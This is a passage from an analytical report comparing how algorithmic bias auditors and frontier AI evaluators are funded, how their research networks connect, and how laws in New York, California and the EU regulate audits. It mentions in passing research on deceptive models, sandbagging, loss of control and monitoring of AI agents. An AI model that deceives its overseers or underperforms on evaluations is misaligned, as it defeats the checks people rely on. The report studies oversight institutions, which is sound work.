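ORCAA began as an S corporation, a US business whose profits are taxable as its owners' income, according to mathbabe. By 2023 its clients included state and federal enforcement agencies, O'Neil told the Senate meetings. ORCAA sells audits, including the annual bias audits that New York City requires, as well as training and governance advice. It also helps developers of health software meet a federal reporting rule. It doesn't list its prices.

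O'Neil described the weakness of this business in an interview with AlgorithmWatch, *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*. She said her clients tended to have good, thoughtful algorithms, while companies with destructive ones "would never hire me to audit them". She had tried to persuade large employers to commission audits of their hiring software because they would be liable if it went wrong, but they didn't believe her. She concluded that the business needed legal standards to work. At the time of the interview, ORCAA had produced only one audit report intended for the public, for Rentlogic, and the contract didn't require Rentlogic to release it.

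### Donors and investors for evaluators

*Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $2,178,700 for general support.

METR's first institutional-scale funding came from a more mixed group of donors. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative hosted by the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, published in October 2024, put METR's share at about $17 million. The initiative's backers, who include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, don't give only to AI safety, and its other choices that year included Food4Education and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation.

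METR has since raised far more. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports METR's August 2026 announcement that it had raised $71 million in six months. METR now thanks seven foundations by name, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. It also lists people from the trading firm Jane Street, the UK AI Security Institute and several individual donors. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

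Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* describes three METR supporters as closely linked to effective altruism: Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR doesn't say how much each donor gave, so its donor list doesn't show what share of its funding comes from effective altruists.

METR also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. In an earlier appeal for donations, probably from 2025, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual employees, within limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total below half of METR's funding. Those limits would have let METR receive 40% of its money from people whose pay and shares depended on the companies it assessed. The new rule removes that conflict, though *Why donate?* doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares.

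Barnes gave a practical reason for needing so much money. Developers' safety arguments depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for those developers, and the developers' pay keeps rising. The money hasn't solved the problem. By September 2026 METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

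### Apollo becomes a company

Like AJL, Apollo started under a fiscal sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The main reasons it gave were that demand for its evaluations was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet, and that safety tools were so far behind the risks that the work needed to be much larger (Apollo Research, 2026). The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price based on an outside valuation. Apollo said it had told its donors that this might happen.

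Apollo has a separate product team, which is starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. The firm 50Y led the company's first round of investment, but Apollo didn't announce the sum. Donations still pay for part of the governance work and some of the research.

The change creates a new conflict of interest. Apollo evaluates models for frontier developers, and its product team gives priority to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage". The same developer could therefore be a subject of Apollo's research and a customer for its software. If Apollo then produced a critical evaluation, it might lose a sale as well as access to the developer's models.

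Apollo's main safeguard is a *mission director*, a board member who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who holds one of three board seats. Apollo has reserved a seat for a second mission director if the board grows to six. Mission directors can influence board decisions but presumably can't veto them.

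### The sums compared

The Ford Foundation gave AJL its earliest listed grant in 2019 and a smaller one in 2020. The table lists both alongside the later sums.

| Recipient | Source of the money | Date | Sum | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJL | Ford Foundation | June 2019 | $212,000 | Core support, one year |
| AJL | MacArthur Foundation | 2019 and 2020 | $70,000 in all | Two named projects |
| AJL | Ford Foundation | April 2020 | $121,330 | Core support, one year |
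| AJL | Ford Foundation | May 2021 | $570,000 | Core support, five years |
| AJL | Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $1,330,000 | Core support, three years |
| AJL | Heising-Simons Foundation | 2023 | $400,000 | Flexible support |
| AJL | Ford Foundation | October 2025 | $710,144 | Core support, two years; possibly part old money |
| ORCAA | Clients | Since 2016 | No published figure | Fees |
| Apollo | Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | $1,535,480 | Startup costs |
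| Apollo | Open Philanthropy | After June 2023 | $2,178,700 | General support |
| Apollo | Investors | Announced January 2026 | No published figure | Shares in the new company |
| METR | Audacious Project | October 2024 | About $17 million | Testing what AI agents can do on their own |
| METR | All donors | Six months to August 2026 | $71 million | Donations |

AJL's grants in the table add up to at most $3.4 million, and Apollo's two come to $3.7 million. METR raised far more than everyone else, with $71 million in six months, about twenty times AJL's listed grants since 2019. The comparison is rough because AJL had other support, including MacArthur's later award, and some of METR's money may be for future years.

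The two kinds of work also cost different amounts. METR competes with the richest technology companies for engineers, while "Gender Shades" relied on public portraits and access to a few products. A smaller budget for audits therefore doesn't by itself show that donors value them less.

### Do different funders pay for the two kinds of work?

The two traditions mostly have different funders. None of the seven foundations on METR's list is among AJL's funders in the table. The way funders classify their grants suggests why. Ford files all five of its AJL grants under "Technology" and two of them also under "Civil and Human Rights". Open Philanthropy files its funding for Apollo under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", in a division for global catastrophic risks. It has other programmes for subjects such as biosecurity, global health and farm animals, but none for discrimination. A team that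 wanted to audit hiring software would therefore have an obvious place to apply at Ford but not at Open Philanthropy.

But some funders support both traditions. The Packard Foundation funds METR and has funded Data & Society, a research institute that studies how technology affects society, for 2023 to 2026. Packard is also one of ten founding partners of Humanity AI, along with Ford and MacArthur. The coalition committed $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

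The coalition's first grants, in 2026, went mainly to organisations on the accountability side. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organisations, including the AI Now Institute and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Another $3 million went to a project led by Data & Society that will ask communities how they want AI to develop. The list includes no frontier evaluator. Packard therefore supports METR directly and, through the coalition, the institute founded by Gebru, one of the best-known critics of AI safety's donors.

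Pew is a weaker case because it supports METR but isn't one of Humanity AI's founding partners or on Data & Society's list of funders. The Gates Foundation gave to Data & Society in 2014 and belongs to the Audacious Project's group of backers, though METR doesn't say which of those backers paid for its work. Governments also pay organizations on both sides. The US National Science Foundation has supported Data & Society, regulators hire ORCAA, and the UK AI Security Institute funds METR.

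Bias auditors and their allies do not always take less money from technology companies than dangerous-capability evaluators do. Data & Society took funding from Microsoft in several years between 2013 and 2017. METR, which evaluates dangerous capabilities, takes no money from AI companies, although it uses their free computing credits.

### Do funders choose the questions?

The grant terms show little sign of direct control. Ford, Heising-Simons and Open Philanthropy mostly gave money for general use. When Ford made the first grant in the table, AJL was three years old and "Gender Shades" had already appeared. Open Philanthropy said its first grant to Apollo supported work on interpretability and on detecting deceptive models, which was Apollo's own plan. In these cases the founders seem to have chosen the subject and then found a funder who liked it.

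Project grants, by contrast, fund specific work. MacArthur paid AJL for one study and one trip, and the Audacious Project paid for Canary, a project to test AI for dangerous capabilities. METR couldn't reasonably spend the Canary grant on studying hiring discrimination. But METR was already studying what AI agents can do on their own, so the grant probably expanded this work without changing its direction.

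Funders can also shape a field without telling anyone what to study. Suppose ten teams want to audit hiring software, ten want to test models for dangerous capabilities, and a donor can afford to fund five. The donor picks five of the capability teams and attaches no conditions. If nobody else pays, only those five teams survive, and the field studies only dangerous capabilities even though no researcher changed their question. Grant databases would list the five funded teams, but not the fifteen refusals or the proposals that nobody wrote because they expected to be turned down.

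Customers influence the work more visibly. An employer that buys a bias audit to comply with New York City's law needs the impact ratios that the law specifies, so lawmakers have in effect decided what the auditor measures. The companies O'Neil most wanted to examine never became clients, so ORCAA didn't study their systems. Apollo's investors are now funding tools for monitoring coding agents, a product that already has buyers. METR says independent funding has been crucial to pursuing "the most promising research directions", which implies that it expects other money to come with more constraints.

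The records contain clearer evidence that fees shape the work than that grants do. This weakens the case for blaming donors in particular, because fees put pressure on both ORCAA in bias auditing and Apollo in dangerous-capability evaluation.

### Did funders cause the separation?

To show this, we would need evidence that auditors and evaluators would have worked together if they had shared funders. Grant records don't provide it. Both groups had chosen their subjects before they received most of this money, so their separate interests may have attracted separate funders. Ford might support AJL because discrimination is a civil-rights problem, and Open Philanthropy might support Apollo because a deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe.

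Money alone also does not easily explain METR's vacancies. METR has raised a great deal and wants more researchers, but the recent recruits Xataka mentions came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If funding were all that kept auditors out, we might expect METR to have hired some by now. Its jobs may need engineering skills that few auditors have, or its staff may know more people at AI developers than in auditing.

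The grants also bear on the distraction argument, which holds that work on catastrophic risks takes resources from work on present harms. Ford made its largest grant to AJL in August 2023, two months after Open Philanthropy's first grant to Apollo, so AJL's support from Ford grew as evaluators' funding did. This counts against a simple version of the argument, but AJL might have received more if evaluators hadn't existed.

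Some donors do weigh competing uses for money. A reader who replied to Barnes's appeal tentatively advised effective altruists to give elsewhere, because METR could attract outside donors. The reader thought this outside money was especially valuable because it otherwise "would not be spent very well by our lights". This is only one person's opinion, but the reader saw outside money for METR as money taken from causes that effective altruists value less. Those causes could include bias audits, though none of the Audacious Project's other choices in 2024 was an auditing group.

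Packard offers a better test because it already funds both sides. Neither METR nor Data & Society mentions a joint project in its list of supporters, but Packard may never have asked for one. Humanity AI's $10 million open call, planned for the summer of 2026, could be more informative. If the coalition rejected several strong joint proposals from auditors and evaluators because they covered catastrophic risk, that would be direct evidence that funders help keep the groups apart. If nobody submitted a joint proposal, the researchers would more likely be the reason the groups stay apart.

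## Who writes with and cites whom

Joint papers show how often auditors and evaluators work together, which grant records can't show. Coauthors have at least agreed on a question, and someone who cites a paper has probably read part of it.

Roytburg and Miller counted joint papers in AI safety and AI ethics, the wider fields that evaluators and auditors belong to. Their figures depend heavily on how they sorted the authors, and readers have to infer part of that procedure from the numbers.

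### How Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and authors

Researchers collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency; AIES, on AI, ethics and society; and SaTML, on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

Roytburg and Miller then listed 114 safety keywords, including evaluators' terms such as "sandbagging" and "dangerous capabilities evaluation", and 102 ethics keywords, including auditors' terms such as "algorithmic audit" and "disparate impact". For every paper with at least one keyword, they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine from the title and abstract whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. Of the 11,831 papers with a keyword, 6,442 remained after this step.

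The model was necessary because the keywords alone were crude. In a test on 225 papers, they identified 90.7% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41.3% and 56%. Two people later checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with the model in 109 cases and the other in 113, and they agreed with each other in 111. Roytburg and Miller report this last result as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. But that is the raw agreement rate, 111 out of 120. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the true value must be lower.

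The model filtered the papers, and keyword matches determined their labels. Each paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by its total matches, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is "mixed". There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers (9.5%).

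Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way, from all their papers together. They left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the network from 20,690 authors to 4,564. Of those, 27.0% were pure safety, 22.0% pure ethics and 51.0% mixed.

The count of mixed authors doesn't show that half of these researchers work in both fields. The safety list includes everyday words such as "testing" and "validation", so an audit of hiring software that mentions validation would count as mixed. An author counts as mixed after one such paper, and people who publish more have more chances to write one.

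### What the 83.1% measures

*Homophily* is the share of ties in a network that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller report 83.1% for the whole author network. Of the ties that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% connect to another safety researcher. Of those that involve an ethics researcher, 68.2% connect to another ethics researcher.

These three numbers fit together exactly if every tie is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or crossing:

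- Crossing ties: 100 − 83.1 = 16.9%
- Safety–safety ties: 16.9 × 73.5 / 26.5 = 46.9%
- Ethics–ethics ties: 16.9 × 68.2 / 31.8 = 36.2%

The last two figures add up to 83.1%. The same arithmetic works, within rounding, for the nine other sets of figures that Roytburg and Miller give for networks of authors and papers. So the figures include no ties to a third, mixed group, although mixed authors make up half the network. Roytburg and Miller must have either dropped the mixed authors or put each of them on one side, but they don't say which.

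Roytburg and Miller almost certainly assigned mixed authors, those with keyword matches from both the safety and ethics lists, to one side, perhaps according to which list supplied more of each author's matches. Under their rule, an author is pure safety only if every match in all of their papers comes from the safety list, and pure ethics only if every match comes from the ethics list. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because every paper in the set has at least one match, and that match would make one of them mixed. If Roytburg and Miller had dropped the mixed authors, no tie would cross between the two sides and homophily would be 100%, but 16.9% of the ties do cross.

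Roytburg and Miller's headline figure is that over four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". If they assigned authors whose papers matched both the safety and ethics lists to one side, many of those collaborations include someone who worked on both. The figure therefore supports only the weaker claim that over four in five collaborations join people who lean the same way.

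Some of that agreement also comes from the method. The papers that create the ties also determine the labels, so each joint paper pushes its authors towards the same side. Suppose that a coin toss decided the subject of every paper, and that an author's side is the subject of most of their papers. Two authors with three papers each, one of them joint, would land on the same side with probability

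(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%

The probability that two coauthors get the same label by chance rises to 75% if they share two of their three papers. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by keeping the coauthorship ties and shuffling the authors' labels. This removes the built-in similarity along with any real preference, so their 83.1% figure looks more surprising than it is. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' subjects and then recalculate the authors' labels. The fields would probably still look separate, but less so.

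Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, but only 46.5% of the links that involve a safety paper lead to another safety paper, and the rest lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of "bridge" authors. Prolific authors have a large effect on such a network, since someone with ten papers creates 45 links and someone with two creates one. Still, every link between a safety paper and an ethics paper means that at least one person worked on both.

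### Hubs and steps

Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, and two who share only a co-author are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of these paths. They compared this figure with the results from the shuffled labels and from a second artificial network, in which they kept each author's number of ties but redrew the ties at random.

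| Share of safety–ethics paths that pass through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Ties redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write with a great many others, and paths between any two groups tend to run through them. The safety and ethics labels account for about five percentage points.

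Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is unusually fragile, because it breaks down faster than in the artificial networks when they remove the hubs. The table gives little support for this. The top 5%'s share of paths falls by 37 points in the actual network, compared with 39 in the artificial network with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with redrawn ties. The top 1%'s share drops to zero after they remove 100 authors, but it also does so in both artificial networks.

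AI safety research also relies on a few people who link its other researchers. *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by social-science PhD students, maps the network of researchers who wrote 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. People with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of the network, but more than 60% of the top quarter when researchers were ranked by how often they lay on the shortest paths between others. Most of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. The students chose the papers by hand, and commenters objected that 200 was too few and that the choice reflected what certain circles regard as the canon.

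The other test in Roytburg and Miller counts how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors connects within a given number of steps.

| Pair | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety–safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Ethics–ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| Safety–ethics | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

A chain of five steps or fewer connects 16.9% of cross-group pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. Roytburg and Miller take the shortfall as confirmation of a split between safety and ethics. But the share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, which such a split can't explain. Ethics research may be scattered among subjects such as healthcare, hate speech and hiring. Within seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group is one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

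The 21.5% is itself puzzling. With random labels, cross-group pairs should be about as reachable as the average pair. If everyone had one of two labels, that average couldn't exceed 20.9%, even if Roytburg and Miller had counted every mixed author as safety:

0.78² × 23.6 + 0.22² × 15.0 + 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 × 16.9 ≈ 20.9

The most likely explanation is that mixed authors were a separate group in this test and raise the average because they are better connected than the rest. If so, part of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% is a difference between specialists and people who publish widely.

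The two fields appear to be separate, since cross-group pairs are the least connected at three steps and safety researchers reach each other much more easily than they reach ethics researchers. But the gap is smaller than 83.1% suggests, and the study doesn't show how much of it lies between auditors and evaluators, who are small parts of the fields that Roytburg and Miller measured. A paper on hate speech can count as ethics, and a paper on image classifiers that fail on unfamiliar pictures can count as safety, though neither has much to do with ORCAA or METR.

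### Auditors and evaluators who are three steps apart

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before or instead of formal publication, because preprints haven't passed peer review and the same work could be counted twice. They acknowledge that they missed industry reports and other influential work. These omissions matter more for evaluators than for auditors, because METR and Apollo Research publish many of their findings as preprints, reports and posts on their own websites, whereas auditors have been able to publish at the FAccT and AIES conferences since 2018.

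A chain that runs mostly outside the study's data connects the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) to METR in three steps:

1. Joy Buolamwini wrote "Actionable Auditing", the follow-up to "Gender Shades", with Deborah Raji.
2. Raji is a listed author of the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, and so is Stephen Casper, who has argued that black-box tests aren't enough.
3. Casper is an author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, and so are Chris Painter of METR and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research.

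In Roytburg and Miller's network, a chain of three steps or fewer connects only 1.8% of safety–ethics pairs. Their data could include at most the first link, through the survey of auditors that Buolamwini and Raji published at FAccT in 2022. The International AI Safety Report wasn't a conference paper, and *Frontier AI Auditing* came out after the period their data covers.

The later links are weak, however. The International AI Safety Report has nearly a hundred listed authors, and some of them may never have spoken to each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48, which makes 1,128 pairs of co-authors. Each contributed to one or more sections, and according to a note, those other than the lead author don't necessarily endorse everything in the paper. *What holds AI safety together* corrects for long author lists by giving each tie a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors. A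 tie from a two-author paper then counts as 1, the tie between Casper and Painter as about 0.15, and the tie between Raji and Casper as about 0.10.

Rumman Chowdhury, who criticised audits of hiring software with Sloane and Moss, has a stronger connection. In 2023 she and nine others wrote a paper on outside scrutiny of frontier language models, which gives each tie between them a weight of 0.33. Four of the nine, Markus Anderljung, Lisa Soder, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, later wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with staff from METR and Apollo Research.

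Two more of that paper's authors have worked with people on the accountability side. A. Feder Cooper also co-wrote Wallach and colleagues' paper on evaluation as social-science measurement. Rishi Bommasani wrote about the social effects of openly available models with 24 others, including Chowdhury, Miranda Bogen, and Alex Engler. Engler had criticised HireVue's use of its audit.

Of these go-betweens, Casper lists MIT as an affiliation in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Bommasani lists Stanford, and Cooper lists AVERI, Miles Brundage's organisation. None lists METR or Apollo Research. *What holds AI safety together* likewise found universities at the centre of its network, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind more inward-looking despite their large output. One commenter suggested that universities might look so central partly because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions.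 The students accepted that the result might be an artefact, and added that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliation.

A researcher's name on an author list is also weak evidence of what the work emphasises. Roytburg and Miller criticise the International AI Safety Report for largely neglecting bias and fairness, although Raji, who has worked on both for years, is among its authors.

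### What "Frontier AI Auditing" cites

Researchers can learn from people they never write with, and citations are the usual way to trace this. Roytburg and Miller decided against using citations, and *What holds AI safety together*, written by students, also deliberately leaves them out. Citations run in one direction and may be critical or just polite, and citation counts are hard to compare fairly in a field that moves quickly and publishes much of its work in posts and preprints. Reading references by hand avoids some of these problems, but only on a very small scale.

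Brundage and colleagues are a useful case because the 48 authors include three people from METR and two from Apollo Research, but nobody from AJL or ORCAA. Of their 73 references numbered 20 to 92, four are central works of the accountability tradition:

| Work | Year | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| "Closing the AI accountability gap" | 2020 | How a company can audit its own algorithms |
| "Actionable Auditing" | 2019 | Whether naming companies led them to fix biased products |
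| "Who Audits the Auditors?" | 2022 | AJL's survey of auditors |
| "Outsider Oversight" | 2022 | How to design a system of third-party audits |

A looser count would add three general works on auditing algorithms and language models, one of them from FAccT in 2024.

At least one of the four citations supports a substantive claim. Brundage and colleagues cite "Actionable Auditing", along with tests by the British and American governments, as existing evidence that outside assessments find problems that developers then fix. They therefore treat a study of biased face-analysis software as evidence that audits of frontier developers would work, which implies that they think one kind of checking can inform the other.

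Raji co-wrote all four works, almost as many of the 73 references as the lead author, Brundage, who co-wrote five. This suggests that evaluators know the accountability literature, but that much of what they know was co-written by one person. Roytburg and Miller's point about dependence on a few connectors may therefore apply to ideas as well as to co-authors.

Brundage and colleagues' paper is a very small sample, and its subject makes a connection more likely. Researchers who propose a system of audits have an obvious reason to read earlier proposals, while those who measure the length of programming tasks a model can finish have much less need to. The paper also lists 28 affiliations, so its references may owe more to the academics than to METR or Apollo Research. The reference list is good evidence that some people in frontier evaluation know the auditors' work, but it doesn't show how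 many do.

The list also can't show whether auditors cite evaluators. The four accountability works appeared between 2019 and 2022, before Apollo Research existed and before METR had its present name, so they could hardly have cited either. Audits of language models published since 2024 would be a fairer test, since they cover some of the same models that METR studies.

### Are the subjects growing more alike?

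Two fields could also come to study more similar topics without sharing authors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. Their 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and the websites of laboratories and researchers. METR is one of their sources, so they included some of the preprints that Roytburg and Miller left out, but not blog posts.

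Researchers converted the titles and abstracts of safety and ethics papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated how similar the two sets were in each year. The sets have grown more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be partly responsible, by making all scientific prose sound the same.

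Abstracts from the two fields may also look similar because both now study language models. A paper on racial bias in a chatbot and a paper on tricking a chatbot into giving bomb-making instructions share much of their vocabulary, even if neither author would find the other's results useful. Similar abstracts are therefore weak evidence that the fields share working methods.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by hand, according to the risks they discuss and the remedies they propose. One of them did all the sorting, using only titles and abstracts. Auditing was one area where ethics and safety research overlapped. Ethics researchers have developed methods for auditing algorithms, while safety researchers use risk assessments and *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Researchers in both fields also worry about unreliable benchmarks, and ethics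 researchers have begun to study jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards.

The two groups differed more in method. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, as ORCAA does when it fills in an Ethical Matrix. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost none of this in AI safety research. Only the safety researchers read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. A hiring auditor could use that technique to see why an agent ranked one applicant below another.

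Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the fields deal with each other: attacking, ignoring, coexisting in separate compartments, and "critical bridging", in which people state their disagreements openly and work together on shared problems. Fields that coexist share a venue or acknowledge each other's concerns, but divide the work so neatly that nobody examines how the pieces fit together. *Frontier AI Auditing* comes closest to this kind of coexistence. Brundage and colleagues rely on the auditors' evidence but leave deployers, and with them most questions of discrimination, to others.

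## Laws and organisations that bring the two together

Lawmakers can put auditors and evaluators under the same rules even if the two groups never write a paper together. Most existing laws cover only one kind of check, but in September 2026 California created a register of auditors that could include both kinds.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It applies to employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs in the city. An employer needs a *bias audit* before it uses such a tool and a new one every year. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

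The employer or the vendor pays for the audit. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so the invented supermarket could publish its ratio of 0.76 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the legal definition, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Outsiders can't tell which, so the researchers called the result "null compliance".

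A related group of researchers interviewed 16 people who worked under the law. Auditors struggled to get data from companies, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases in the same companies. About three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software went to the wrong place. The department relied on complaints, but rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved, let alone that an audit is missing.

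### Audits of frontier developers

Illinois's SB 315 is the nearest equivalent for evaluators. From 2028 it requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. New York City also requires a yearly outside audit, but that audit examines how an employer chooses candidates, while the Illinois audit examines the company that built the model. A developer that used software to hire staff in New York City could face both, and neither law would give the two audit teams a reason to talk to each other.

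Other American rules for developers depend less on auditors. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

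Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an external auditor and create a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts this federal preference for self-regulation with the bills that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was signing in the same weeks.

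### One European act, two kinds of check

The European Union's AI Act addresses both subjects, but in separate parts. One part covers *high-risk* uses, including recruitment software. Suppliers of this software will have to examine their data for bias and document how the system works, but they may certify their own compliance. Another part covers general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find.

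A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the second set of duties. It names four risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the code normally have to bring in independent evaluators unless, for example, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. An outsider is therefore more likely to check a frontier model than a hiring tool, whereas in New York City the reverse is true.

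The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a joint audit. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. They must also assess several systemic risks, including discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public health, and harm to children. One team may therefore have to judge how a company has dealt with very different harms. That team usually comes from a large accounting or consulting firm, so the law combines these subjects in one audit but doesn't bring their specialists together. AI Now's complaint that auditors have too much discretion over what "systemic risk" means applies to every harm on the list.

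### California's register

California's two laws regulate AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of them, and SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier, in which the state designates auditors with proven expertise as *independent verification organisations*. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a *covered AI audit* as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering.

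The definition mentions neither bias nor catastrophe. California has laws against discrimination and a law on frontier models, so bias auditors and dangerous-capability evaluators could both need to register. Supporters of the laws also had both kinds of risk in mind. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that outside auditors were essential to keep AI safe "for our communities and critical infrastructure". Omidyar Network (2026), the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, supported the bills together as a framework for "AI safety and accountability".

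Neither law requires anyone to commission an audit. The text of the second law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly rules out making an audit a condition of building or using AI in the state. An audit could still benefit a company that is sued over harm caused by an AI system, because having had one to an approved standard is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* interprets this to mean that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the exact meaning is unclear.

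SB 813 as first proposed in 2025 offered a much larger benefit, civil immunity for AI products certified by private bodies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) attributes the bill to an organisation called Fathom. By January 2026 the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards, but legislators removed the commission and the state-written standards in August. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change but still thought a separate Californian system premature. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

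According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, one of the deleted passages would also have counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit, whether or not any law required compliance with that standard. A test for dangerous capabilities would easily have fitted that description. Under the enacted definition, such a test counts only if it helps to establish that a company's controls comply with state law.

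Here is how the definition would probably apply to work like that of the organisations in this report:

| Work | Covered AI audit? |
|---|---|
| ORCAA checks an employer's controls against California's discrimination law | Probably |
| METR checks whether a developer follows the safety framework it published under SB 53 | Probably |
| METR measures a model's time horizon | Probably not, since this tests the model's ability and not the company's controls |
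| Researchers buy access to a product and test it uninvited, as in "Gender Shades" | Probably not, since they never see the company's controls |
| An auditor checks the child-safety measures of a companion chatbot | Probably |

The last row comes from SB 1119, another law of September 2026, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. These audits belong to neither tradition, but they may be among the first compulsory audits the register covers. The agency in charge of the register can adopt regulations, so it could still clarify the doubtful cases.

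### What the register would change

A registered auditor may accept a reasonable fee, but not if it has another relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It also may not audit its own work. These rules would affect both traditions. ORCAA could go on charging its clients, but couldn't audit a control it had designed for one of them. Apollo Research, which sells tools for monitoring coding agents, might have to turn down an audit of a developer that relied on them. Accenture's large joint business with Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with the rule on other relationships. The agency might also have to decide whether METR's free computing credits count as a financial interest.

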